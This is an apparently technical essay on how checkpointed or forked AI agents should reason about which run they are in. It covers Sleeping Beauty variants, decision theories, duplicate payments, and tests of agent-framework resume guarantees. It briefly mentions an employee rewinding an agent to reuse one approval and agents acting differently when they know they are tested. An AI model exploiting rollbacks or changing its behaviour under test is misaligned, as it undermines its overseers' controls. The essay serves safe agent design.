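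*Are you more real if you're really forgetful?*, a later forum discussion, considers a smaller loss. Two worlds differ by only one photon, and in one of them a person sees a faint red flash and then forgets it completely. While the memory lasts, an ideal reasoner with access to the person's mind could tell which world that mind was in. Before the flash, the reasoner could only narrow it down to the pair, and presumably the same is true once the memory is gone. In this sense, forgetting enlarges the set of worlds a person may be in by removing evidence, as a rollback of the agent state does.

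In the anthropic trilemma, a person who exists as software tries to improve their odds in a lottery with temporary copies instead of lost memories. They buy a ticket with one chance in a billion of winning, then suspend their program until after the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer wakes a trillion copies for ten seconds, then merges them into one that continues. If it loses, only one copy wakes. If every copy counts equally, someone who has just woken should favour having won by 1,000 to 1. The merged copy still remembers winning, so the person seems to have won the lottery by using a little extra computing power.

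An operator could try the same thing with an agent. Suppose one job in 100 passes a difficult test. After every pass, the harness forks that job into 1,000 runs, then deletes all but one.

| Over 1,000 jobs | Runs in passing jobs | Runs in failing jobs | Share in passing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forks | 10 | 990 | 1 percent |
| While the forks exist | 10,000 | 990 | 91 percent |
| After the deletions | 10 | 990 | 1 percent |

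If an agent does not yet know its result and could be in any of the runs in the middle row, the thirder's correct credence that its job has passed is 0.91. The puzzle arises if the agent keeps this credence for the next ten seconds because a run that has passed will still have passed then. This would give 0.91 for the last row too, but it leaves out the deletions. Each passing run has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of continuing, so 10 of the 10,000 remain, which restores the original 1 percent.

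Merging identical copies arguably deletes nobody, because the one that remains continues them all. Ten jobs pass the test whether or not this is right. If it is right, each passing run can be sure that it will continue, and the figures in the table cannot be the chances of a single run moving from row to row. Under one proposed solution that accepts this, the person should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. That is odd as a forecast for one life, but not as two separate estimates of where a run is likely to be at different times.

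*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* replaces the question of what the person should expect with what he would give up now to benefit his later copies. In its version, a copy cares about its own welfare while it exists and afterwards about the average welfare of the remaining copies. Such a person would not give up a chocolate bar now so that one copy could have two after a win. Because he averages their welfare, a trillion winners count for no more than one, so making the copies doesn't make the ticket more valuable to him. Someone who added up the copies' welfare would value the ticket more because he cares about the total, although the chance of winning would still be one in a billion.

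## How credence should guide action when other runs make the same choice

Just before it pays the supplier, the agent in the payment case has a credence of about 0.048 (as a thirder) or 0.025 (as a halfer) that the money has already been sent. Neither credence alone determines what it should do. If a crash sends the agent back to the checkpoint, the restored run faces the same decision with the same context, so it will very probably decide the same way. Decision theorists disagree about whether a run should take this into account.

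An agent using *causal decision theory* evaluates an action by the effects it would have. A run that follows this theory treats other runs' choices as fixed unless it can influence them.

Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an action by how good an outcome it should expect on learning that it has taken that action. A run that follows this theory treats its own choice as evidence of what similar runs choose.

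In his 2019 paper, Conitzer illustrates the difference between causal and evidential reasoning with two self-driving cars of the same make that meet on the road. Each can drive aggressively or defensively. Driving aggressively is better for each car whatever the other does, but both do better if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively. A car that reasons causally drives aggressively because it cannot affect the other car, while one that reasons evidentially drives defensively because the other car runs the same algorithm.

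The payment figures below assume that the model is almost certain to pick one particular option, so that every pass in a job makes the same choice despite random sampling.

### Paying for a check

A duplicate payment costs the firm $500. The agent can check with the bank whether the payment has gone out. The bank's answer is always correct, but it charges for each check. An agent that doesn't check makes the payment. Checking doesn't change the 5 percent crash rate, and a restored run doesn't remember an earlier check, so an agent that always checks makes 1.05 checks per job on average.

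At $15 per check, always checking costs 1.05 × 15 = $15.75 per job and never checking costs 0.05 × 500 = $25, so the agent should check. At $30 per check, always checking costs $31.50, so the agent should not check.

These sums compare whole policies from the operator's position before the job starts. A run has to choose during the job, and its choice depends on both its credence and its decision theory.

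A causal halfer reasons that checking now saves $500 only if the payment has already gone out, so the expected saving is 0.025 × 500 = $12.50. It therefore skips a check that costs $15, which is a mistake. A causal thirder calculates an expected saving of (0.05 ÷ 1.05) × 500 = $23.81, so it checks if the cost is $15 but not if it is $30.

An evidential halfer gives the crash history a credence of 0.05 and expects both passes in that history to make the same choice it makes now. If each check costs *c* dollars, the expected cost of checking is 0.95*c* + 0.05 × 2*c* = 1.05*c*, and the expected cost of not checking is 0.05 × $500 = $25. The operator's own calculation gives the same figures.

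An evidential thirder gives the crash history a credence of 0.10 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.095. When a check costs $30, it expects checking to cost 0.905 × 30 + 0.095 × 60 = $32.86 and not checking to cost 0.095 × 500 = $47.62. It therefore checks, although checking costs the operator an average of $6.50 more per job. The thirder rule doubles the weight of the crash history because that history contains two passes, and evidential reasoning then counts the full $500 loss at each pass.

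| | At $15 | At $30 | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Check | Don't check | $23.81 |
| Causal thirder | Check | Don't check | $23.81 |
| Evidential halfer | Check | Don't check | $23.81 |
| Causal halfer | Don't check | Don't check | $12.50 |
| Evidential thirder | Check | Check | $43.48 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both match the best policy at every price. At a price of $15, the causal halfer would waste $9,250 over 1,000 jobs.

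### Bets against Beauty

Philosophers found the same pattern in bets. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time, although together they guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes one that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket worth 30 if the coin lands Tails. At each waking, she pays 10 for a ticket worth 20 if it landed Heads.

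| | Sunday ticket | Waking tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −15 | +10 | −5 |
| Tails | +15 | −10 and −10 | −5 |

A causal halfer considers each of these tickets fair and would want them all on slightly better terms. A causal thirder values the waking ticket at only 20/3, so she refuses it.

In 2008, Kai Draper and Joel Pust replied that an evidential halfer also refuses. If she buys the waking ticket now, she expects to buy it at every waking, so she has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 20. Draper and Pust offered a different Dutch book, in which Beauty learns that it is Monday before she bets. A halfer who updates as Lewis does then gives Heads a credence of 2/3 and will pay 20 for a ticket worth 30 on Heads. With the same Sunday ticket, she again loses 5 either way. Evidential reasoning doesn't protect her, because no other waking shares her information. Double-halfers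 avoid this loss because their credence stays at 1/2.

Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both safe from Dutch books in a class of such problems. Let *x*(*h*) be the net payoff of a single bet in history *h*, and let *n*(*h*) be the number of times the agent is offered the bet in that history. The causal thirder weights the payoff of a single bet by P(*h*) × *n*(*h*). The evidential halfer weights each history by P(*h*) alone but expects to make the bet all *n*(*h*) times, and so counts a total payoff of *n*(*h*) × *x*(*h*). Both therefore accept when the sum of P(*h*) × *n*(*h*) × *x*(*h*) over all histories is above zero.

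A bookie who has more information than Beauty can win against a thirder too. On Sunday he sells her a ticket on Heads, and on Monday, but not Tuesday, he sells her a ticket on Tails at her new odds. Hitchcock required the bookie to know no more than she does, as if he slept and forgot alongside her. A counterparty who can see that an agent has just been restored from a checkpoint has this kind of advantage, so the agent's losses to him would not show that its credences were irrational.

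*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for Beauty's problem, so Hitchcock's bets prove nothing against them. A halfer can consistently take this position. In the payment case, the agent would then give up causal reasoning, keep its credence of 0.025, and still pay up to $23.81 for a check.

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves the stronger result that causal thirders get the highest expected total in every *additive* problem. A problem is additive if the agent's actions change neither the number of wakings nor what it knows at each, and each action adds its own amount to the total regardless of the others. The payment case is additive, but a job is not if the agent can stop and report an error and the harness responds by restarting the job.

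### Runs that are similar but not identical

Evidential reasoning has a further problem when runs differ in noticeable details that don't affect their choices. In Conitzer's Dutch book, Beauty wakes in a coloured room on both Monday and Tuesday and forgets the first waking. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. If a second coin lands Grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands Opposite, Tuesday's room is white or black, whichever Monday's was not.

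When Beauty wakes in a white room, three of the four equally likely cases remain: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each contains two wakings, one of them in a white room, so both halfers and thirders give each case 1/3. Their credence in Opposite is therefore 2/3.

On Sunday, the bookie sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 42 on Grey. In every white or black room, but never in a grey one, he offers a ticket for 24 that pays 33 on Opposite.

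| Second coin | Sunday ticket | Waking tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |

The Sunday ticket has an expected payout of 21, which is more than its price, so everybody buys it. A causal reasoner refuses the waking ticket because it pays 2/3 × 33 = 22 on average, less than its price of 24. An evidential reasoner in a white room thinks that if she buys now, she also buys in the black room. She would then gain 18 on Opposite and lose 24 on Grey, so her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She therefore buys, and her bets together lose 2 however the coins land.

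Her mistake comes from a biased selection of cases. Buying in a black room loses money only when the rooms are black then grey. Being in a white room rules that case out, so she counts the gains from buying in black rooms but not the losses.

She could avoid the loss by treating her choice as evidence only about wakings with exactly the same information. Conitzer finds this implausible unless she has reason to think that colour affects her decisions. Somebody who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left would expect Kim to be kind to a person on her right too. The same applies to forked workers whose contexts differ only in a session number, because a model that doesn't use the number will make the same decision in each. The loss can also occur without forgetting. In another of Conitzer's versions, two copies wake in separate rooms, bet from one joint account and lose in the same way.

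The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends evidential reasoners who weight wakings as thirders do against Dutch book arguments and the charge of double counting. One possible defence is that a person who has woken should do what is best by her present beliefs, whatever she would have planned on Sunday. Conitzer allows halfers the same defence. It is less useful to an operator, who pays for every check in a job, not just the one that a particular run considers worthwhile.

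Building on Briggs's result, Conitzer suggested in 2019 that it may not matter which theory of self-locating belief an AI system with imperfect recall uses, provided that the theory is paired with the right decision theory. The payment case supports this suggestion, but the coloured rooms case shows its limits, because there the evidential halfer loses money and the causal thirder does not. The suggestion also covers only what an agent does. An agent that has to tell the operator how likely it is that the supplier has been paid must still choose between 0.048 and 0.025.

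### The absent-minded driver

In the payment case, the number of passes doesn't depend on whether the agent checks, but in Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, the number of decisions depends on what the agent chooses. A driver comes to two intersections, X and then Y, which look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving the road at X is worth 0, leaving it at Y is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

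Let *p* be the probability that he continues at an intersection. He passes both with probability *p*² and leaves at Y with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so

expected payoff = *p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The expected payoff is highest where its slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero. The best probability of continuing is therefore 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. A driver who cannot randomise does best by always continuing, for a payoff of 1.

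The driver who cannot randomise has planned to continue at both intersections. When he reaches one and reconsiders, he gives each a credence of 1/2, because his plan takes him through both. Leaving now appears to be worth 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing. But he would have reasoned the same way at X, so he would have left there and got nothing.

The driver who planned on 2/3 also seems to have a reason to change his mind. He reaches Y two-thirds as often as X, so as a thirder his credence in being at X is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. From Y, the expected payoff is *p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*. If he keeps the credence fixed and chooses a new *p* for this intersection and any later one, he expects

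3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*)

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, describe this as a conflict between two principles. One is to keep to a plan unless new information arrives or tastes change. The other is to maximise expected payoff given one's present beliefs.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ but do not conflict. They argue that the driver at one intersection can decide only what to do there and takes his behaviour at the other as given. Suppose he continues at the other intersection with probability 2/3.

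- If he continues now, he gets an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 from X, or 1 from Y. The expected payoff is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.
- If he leaves now, he gets 0 at X or 4 at Y. The expected payoff is 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from 2/3. This is a causal thirder's calculation.

Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded that Aumann and colleagues' calculation is the only reasonable one. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead somebody to regard a change of action as a single event when identical circumstances will recur. The objection is stronger for software, since the model would have the same probabilities at both intersections. But the calculation can still be used to test a plan, even if the driver could never carry out the change in question.

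If the driver cannot randomise, neither continuing nor leaving passes the test. If he plans to continue, leaving looks better, as shown above. If he plans to leave, he must be at X, and he would get 4 by continuing now and leaving at Y. An agent whose harness always takes the most probable token may be in this position. It can still follow its best available plan, which is to continue, but it can't find that plan by testing one action at a time.

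Other ways of reasoning at the intersection lead to other probabilities. If the driver revises his plan for this intersection and any later one, and his credence must fit the revised plan, the only stable answer is to continue with probability 4/9. A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, lets the credence change along with *p* and maximises (8*p* − 6*p*²) ÷ (1 + *p*), which gives about 0.53. This counts a trip through both intersections twice although it pays only once, as the commenter explains, and is the same error the evidential thirder makes.

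| Reasoning | Probability of continuing | Expected payoff for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, causal thirder or evidential halfer | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Evidential thirder | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Revising this and later choices, with credence to fit | 0.444 | 1.185 |

Even when following the best plan, a thirder driver at an intersection expects a payoff of 8/5, although he expected 4/3 when he set out and already knew he would reach an intersection. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) observe in *The Forgetful Passenger* that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without any new information. An operator who wants a forecast for a whole job should therefore not use a thirder agent's estimate from partway through.

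### When choice at a point agrees with the best policy

In Conitzer's game Three Awakenings, Beauty wakes on three days that she cannot tell apart and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. The game involves no coin and no dispute about credence.

Suppose she is sure that she makes the same choice on both of the other days. If she presses Left on those days, pressing Right today raises her payment from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on those days, pressing Right today raises her payment from nothing to $100. Causal reasoning favours Right in both cases. She reasons this way on all three days and receives $100, whereas an evidential reasoner presses Left each day and receives $200.

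A false belief could even help Beauty. In a variation, she has a 99 percent chance of being in this game and a 1 percent chance of being in another, which pays $100 for every press of Left. If she mistakenly swapped the two probabilities, she would press Left and earn more on average. Conitzer concludes that earnings are an unreliable guide to correct credences when the wakings need to coordinate.

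In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld, Conitzer and colleagues (2023) call a policy an equilibrium for a causal thirder if she would not want to change her action at any point while following the policy at all the others. They show that these equilibria are exactly the policies that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test for a maximum. Roughly, a policy passes if no slight change to its probabilities would raise the expected payoff to first order. The best policy always passes, but worse policies can pass too, so checking the choice at each point separately does not guarantee that the agent finds the best policy.

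Three Awakenings has both kinds. If Beauty presses Right with probability *r*, independently each time, her expected payment is

200(1 − *r*)³ + 900*r*(1 − *r*)² + 100*r*³

The best policy is *r* ≈ 0.146, which pays about $221, and a causal thirder who has adopted it has no reason to leave it. But always pressing Right is also an equilibrium, although it pays only $100, so a causal thirder who starts with a different policy may never find the best one.

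In the corresponding equilibrium for an evidential double-halfer, a change of action applies at every point where the agent has the same information. When all the points share the same information, as in Three Awakenings and the payment case, this amounts to choosing the best policy. When runs have different information, the agent treats its behaviour in the other situations as fixed, so it can also settle on a policy that isn't the best. For instance, two workers with different labels might both save files in an old format because each takes it as given that the other does.

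Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues report in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) that every game of this kind has at least one causal equilibrium. This holds only if players can choose at random, since the driver who cannot randomise has no causal equilibrium.

### Choosing the policy directly

An operator can instead compare policies before the task starts and give the agent the best one. In the payment case, the best policy is to check whenever a check costs less than 500 × 0.05 ÷ 1.05. The operator needs to know the crash rate and the cost of a duplicate, but no run has to estimate which pass it is on.

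Dai's post recommends this for the driver, who can remember or recompute the best plan at each intersection and then carry it out. The post links the approach to *updateless decision theory*, which was developed largely on the same forum. A commenter concedes that the approach is unsatisfying as an account of belief because it doesn't use the probability of being at X.

Working out a complete policy can also be very hard. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that even finding an evidential equilibrium is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Conitzer points out that researchers already have many tools for forming beliefs and for making decisions based on them, and that separating the two tasks can help enormously in complex environments. An agent on a long job will meet situations its operator didn't plan for, and it will need a credence to reason about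 them.

A more ambitious theory tells agents always to act as they would have committed themselves to act, as *functional decision theory* generally does. Conitzer objects with an example in which a perfect predictor gives an agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would otherwise cause a disaster for everybody, equivalent to a loss of $1,000. The theory tells the agent to cause the disaster even if the agent learns of the offer only after the predictor has decided not to pay. This is a strong objection to a general theory of rational action, but it is less of a problem for an operator who sets a policy for a known job and counts the losses in every history.

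Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether a causal reasoner could reach the best policy by changing its self-locating beliefs rather than its decision theory. They begin with Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a million dollars in an opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box and leave a smaller, visible sum. A causal reasoner would normally take both, since the opaque box is already full or empty. But the predictor may have made its prediction by simulating the agent, and the agent may be in that simulation. If so, its choice causes the box to be filled or left empty. A causal agent that gives this enough credence, and cares what the real run receives, may take only the opaque box. An agent that can't tell a trial run from a live one could reason the same way if its operator uses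 the trial to decide what the live run may do.

### One task and several identical workers

Exactly one of *n* forked workers should send an invoice. They share a goal but have the same context and cannot communicate. Each worker's credence that it is in any particular position is 1/*n*, but this doesn't help it decide whether to send.

If all the workers take their most probable action, either all of them send the invoice or none does. They can succeed only by acting at random. If each sends it with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

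probability that exactly one sends it = *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The slope of this expression is *n*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻² × (1 − *np*), so the best choice is *p* = 1/*n*. The probability of success is then (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Workers | Probability that each acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.387 | 0.264 |
| Very many | 1/*n* | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.264 |

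A causal worker has no reason to depart from this policy, because acting and holding back are equally likely to succeed. With ten workers, acting succeeds if none of the other nine acts, which has probability 0.9⁹ = 0.387. Holding back succeeds if exactly one of the nine acts, which has probability 9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁸, also 0.387. An evidential worker that chooses its probability of acting, and expects the others to have chosen the same one, arrives at 1/*n* directly.

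The best probability of sending changes if the two kinds of failure have different costs. In the original invoice case, a missing invoice cost $60 and a duplicate cost $40. If two workers each send the invoice with independent probability *p*, the expected cost is 60(1 − *p*)² + 40*p*². This reaches its minimum of $24 at *p* = 0.6. The operator would pay $40 if both always sent the invoice and $60 if neither did.

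Workers that differ can sometimes do better than identical ones. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss Itzhak Gilboa's version of the driver problem, in which two separate agents handle the intersections and each is equally likely to act first. If one always continues and the other always leaves, the average payoff is 2, which no single driver can achieve. Identical workers can divide these roles only if their contexts differ in some way, and giving each worker a label would be enough.

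### Whether the runs share a goal

The calculations so far assume that all the runs serve one operator, so they add up every run's gains and losses. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows how much depends on this assumption. At each waking, Beauty may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. Armstrong asks how much she should be willing to pay, using only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2 and the fact that she makes the same decision at every waking.

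| What she cares about | Expected gain at price *x* | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain over all wakings | 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* | 2/3 |
| Average gain per waking | 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* | 1/2 |
| Only her own gain, as one particular body | 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/4 × *x* | 2/3 |
| Only her own gain, as whoever wakes after Heads | 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* | 1/2 |

The last two rows are for a version with two bodies. One body, chosen at random, wakes after Heads, and both wake after Tails. A Beauty who identifies with one body loses *x* after Heads only half the time.

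The prices of 2/3 and 1/2 equal the thirder's and halfer's credences in Tails, but the prices result from different goals. Armstrong argues that probability is the wrong tool for these problems, since the usual arguments from long-run frequencies and bets cannot establish a single answer. That conclusion is stronger than the table requires. An agent may still have to report a credence that nobody will bet on, and Armstrong's method doesn't supply one.

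The method does make the thirder's confidence that there are a thousand runs less puzzling. Say one run and 1,000 runs are equally likely, and each run can buy a coupon that pays £1 if there are 1,000. A run that adds up the gains across all runs should pay up to 1,000/1,001 of a pound for the coupon, even if it isn't almost certain that there are 1,000 runs. The price is high because 1,000 coupons would win if there are 1,000 runs, but only one would lose if there is one run.

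For agents that are not identical, Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the decisions two agents can jointly reach, such as "both decide alike". A linking is *self-confirming* if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. An agent that follows *anthropic decision theory* adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises its expected utility given that linking and the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. Armstrong does not claim this theory is ideal. If the agents have different interests, as with two cars with different owners, they also need to agree on how to divide what they gain by cooperating.

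In the payment case, the runs serve one firm and spend from one account, so the total cost is what matters, and a check is worth up to $23.81. A designer could accidentally train the agent to undervalue the check. If training rewarded a low average cost per run within each job, the $500 duplicate payment would count as $250 for each of the two runs in a crashed job. Not checking would then appear to cost 0.05 × 250 = $12.50, and the agent would skip a $15 check, as a causal halfer does, even if its credences were correct.

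## What to tell the agent, what to log and what it should assume by default

An agent has to divide its credence among several runs only while it cannot tell them apart, and the operator can often end that uncertainty by adding information to the context. One useful source is an *effect log*, which records irreversible actions and is stored outside the agent state. The table compares it with four other remedies.

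| What the operator provides | What the agent learns | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A run label | Which branch it is in | How many branches exist and what they have done |
| An attempt counter outside the agent state | How many attempts have started | Whether an earlier attempt acted |
| The current time | How long ago the checkpoint or scheduled start was | Which of several simultaneous branches it is in |
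| An effect log | Which recorded actions have taken place | Which run it is in |
| The harness's restart and fork rules | Which histories are possible | Where it is in the actual one |

The harness has to add a label after the fork, because every copy inherits everything already in the context. Suppose the harness is equally likely to start four workers or eight, and one worker reads the label "worker 3". It now knows which worker it is, but there would be a worker 3 in either case. A thirder's credence in eight workers falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A halfer who reapplies the halfer rule stays at 1/2, and one who updates as Lewis does drops to 1/3. If the label were "worker 3 of 8", all of them would know how many workers there are.

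Labels also let identical workers divide a task. Ten unlabelled workers have at best a 0.387 chance that exactly one of them sends an invoice. If they are numbered and told that only worker 1 should send it, exactly one will, provided worker 1 finishes. If worker 1 crashes, the others can't tell from their labels that nobody sent the invoice.

If the attempt counter is in a file that the harness restores along with the agent, the restored run reads "attempt 1" again. The harness therefore has to keep the counter elsewhere and increment it before each attempt begins, since a crashed attempt never reaches the end. "Attempt 2" then shows that an earlier attempt started, but not whether that attempt sent anything. A clock doesn't show this either, and it can't distinguish two branches that start at the same moment.

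An effect log is more useful to an agent that is about to pay a supplier, because it can show whether the payment went out, whichever run made it. The harness should write to the log twice, once before the payment and once when the bank replies. An entry with a request but no result means the payment may or may not have gone through. L3M, a runtime by Eisenach and colleagues, also stores a record of each action before starting it.

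Suppose 20 jobs in 1,000 crash between the two log entries. The agent has to query the bank only for those 20, which costs $300 in total at $15 per query. In the earlier payment case, an agent that checked on every pass would spend $15,750 over 1,000 jobs.

The agent can use a description of the harness's rules to work out which histories are possible, then apply either credence rule to them. The description should include the crash rate, the limit on attempts, what a restore covers and whether branches share files. Operators should base it on tests of their own harness, because a framework's documentation can be wrong about what a restart repeats.

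### Returning an old result or opening a new branch

Even with an effect log, a restored agent may ask for a payment again. Zheng and colleagues propose a system called ACRFence that sits between the agent and its tools and handles such requests. In the example of the $500 transfer to Bob, it would work as follows:

1. The agent requests the transfer. ACRFence lets it through and records the tool, the arguments, the branch and the conditions on the machine, along with the bank's response.
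2. A crash sends the agent back to its checkpoint, and it requests a transfer again. A small language model compares the new request with the record. It should ignore details that normally change between runs, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that express intent, such as the amount and recipient.
3. If the requests match, ACRFence returns the old response without contacting the bank.
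4. If they differ, for instance because the agent now wants to pay Carol, ACRFence blocks the request and shows the earlier record. To go ahead, somebody has to open a new branch explicitly, with its own identifier.

ACRFence would also warn an agent that is about to reuse a single-use approval. In Zheng and colleagues' example, an employee has an agent delete one customer's data with a manager's approval. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data under the same approval.

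When ACRFence returns an old response, the agent may still not know whether it is the original run or the restored one. But it no longer needs to know, because requesting the payment is now the right action either way, so the case fails the third test for a self-location problem.

The comparison can go wrong in either direction. Suppose Bob has sent two invoices for $500 each, and the crash comes after the agent pays the first. The restored agent's two payment requests could both match the record of that payment, and Bob would never receive the second. If the comparison treats a harmless change of wording as a change of intent, it blocks a legitimate retry. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparing model could misclassify requests and that an attacker could try to fool it.

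It would help with both problems if the agent formed the payment reference from the invoice number instead of generating it at random. Every run would then produce the same reference for the same debt, and a bank that recognises repeated references can reject the duplicate payment without judging what the agent intended.

### What tests of resume guarantees found

Khan judged the five frameworks mentioned earlier against six guarantees that a framework should give when it pauses, restores or forks an agent. The table lists the main failures.

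| Guarantee | What it requires | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | Work continues from the last recorded state | CrewAI rebuilt the state from its starting values |
| Effect exactly-once | An outside effect happens no more than once on a branch | LangGraph and CrewAI repeated completed work after a crash |
| Fork determinism | Each new branch follows its own input | LangGraph gave a new branch the first branch's answer |
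| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save malformed data | LangGraph saved it without an error |
| Consume-once | One approval takes effect only once | LangGraph failed when several processes used an approval at the same time |
| Recovery determinism | The same saved record always leads to the same recovery | LangGraph, the only framework tested for this, passed |

Some failures left no trace in the framework's own state. When CrewAI repeated a completed step, the counter still ended at 11, the value for a single run, because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from the beginning. Only Khan's separate record of outside effects showed the second run. An agent that checked the framework's state would have concluded that the step had run only once, so before making a payment, an agent should check with the bank or an independent log.

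The approval test had the most worrying result. Khan paused a LangGraph job for a person's approval, then had several processes deliver the same approval at the same time. With 16 processes, the approved step ran 16 times in each of ten trials, on both databases tested. The risk lasts as long as the step takes to run, because LangGraph does not record the approval as used until the step finishes. If the step waits for a language model's reply, another process can start a duplicate during the wait.

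Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in the shared database, which accepts only one claim. In an early version, the harness made the claim when it wrote the approval to storage, so the database refused the losing process only after that process had run its step. The working version makes the claim when the harness reads the saved state, before the step starts, and the step ran once in every trial. The fix is optional because inspecting a paused job can also take the claim, unless the caller marks the request as an inspection.

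Khan also proves that some mistakes are unavoidable without a label. Suppose a harness receives the same answer to the same approval request twice. The second delivery may be an accidental repeat, which the harness should ignore, or a person may want a new branch that starts from the same answer. If everything available to the harness, including the messages, is identical in both cases, no rule can handle both correctly. A harness that chooses at random will still be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. The harness is then in much the same position as the agent, and an explicit label for new branches solves the problem. On a new branch, the approved effect may rightly happen again. If even a requested repeat would be unacceptable, the payment service has to refuse it.

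The LangGraph fork failure also appeared in all 80 trials with two Claude models, as expected if the fault is in the framework. DBOS, which is designed to keep programs running correctly through crashes, passed all of Khan's tests but took about three to five times as long to respond to an approval. The results apply to particular versions and do not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. Khan worked alone, also designed the repair, and had not yet released the full test code.

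Published research offers operators little other guidance. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 provided any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's state was corrupted, or what resources it required. Their count combines restoring an agent's memory, reversing a partly finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world, and they expect the last to be even rarer. They describe the numbers as estimates rather than a complete count, but they searched especially hard for work on rollback, so they are unlikely to have found so little because they neglected the subject.

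### Default beliefs for an agent told nothing

Many agents will have no label, log or description of their harness. Four defaults are reasonable for them:

- An earlier run may already have acted.
- Before an irreversible action that would be costly to repeat, check whether it has already happened.
- An empty memory is not evidence that the outside world is untouched.
- The present branch may not be the one that the harness keeps.

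All four hold under both credence rules, although the numbers differ. For the first two rows of the table, suppose that 1 percent of jobs restart once after a $500 payment. For the last row, suppose the harness is equally likely to run one continuation or to run eight and keep one at random.

| Default | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that an earlier run has paid | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
| Highest price worth paying for a check | At least $4.95 | $2.50 or $4.95, depending on decision theory |
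| Change in credence from an empty memory | None | None |
| Credence that this branch will be kept | 0.22 | 0.56 |

The first default follows whenever the agent can't rule out a history in which it acts and then returns to the same information, because both rules give the later point in that history some credence. An operator's reliable assurance that the job will run only once would be enough to rule it out.

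The agent can decide whether to check without settling the dispute between halfers and thirders. Looking up an invoice usually costs far less than $2.50, the lowest price in the table, so checking is the better choice under every combination of credence rule and decision theory. The agent should check just before it acts, because another run could pay the invoice after an earlier check. If no check is possible, it can use a reference based on the task, or ask a person when a duplicate would be worse than a delay. Some actions, such as raising a fire alarm, should not wait, because a second alarm does little harm and a late one could be disastrous.

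An empty memory is no evidence here about whether the agent is on its first or second attempt, because a reset makes the probability of finding it empty 1 in both cases. An empty notes folder, however, is some evidence of a first attempt, like the empty sent-messages folder in the earlier example.

The last default affects the order in which an agent acts. Suppose it has to replace a customer's hotel booking. If it cancels the old room first and the harness then discards its branch, the customer may have nowhere to stay. It should book the new room first if the old one can still be cancelled afterwards. The agent also shouldn't use the fact that its branch will probably be discarded as a reason to act carelessly, since a real cancellation stays in force even if the harness deletes the run that made it.

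These defaults call for a search for earlier runs only when repeating an action would have serious consequences, so they need not make agents slow and suspicious, as constant checking would. In those cases, a search can be justified even if the agent's credence that an earlier run already took the action is well below 1 percent.

### Reasons to leave an agent uncertain

Designers may have good reasons to withhold some information that would help an agent locate itself. Conitzer mentions poker programs whose designers make them forget some details of play to keep the calculations manageable. Privacy is a more common reason, as in the earlier example of a system that serves several users. Testers may also avoid telling an agent whether it is being tested, since knowing this could change how it behaves.

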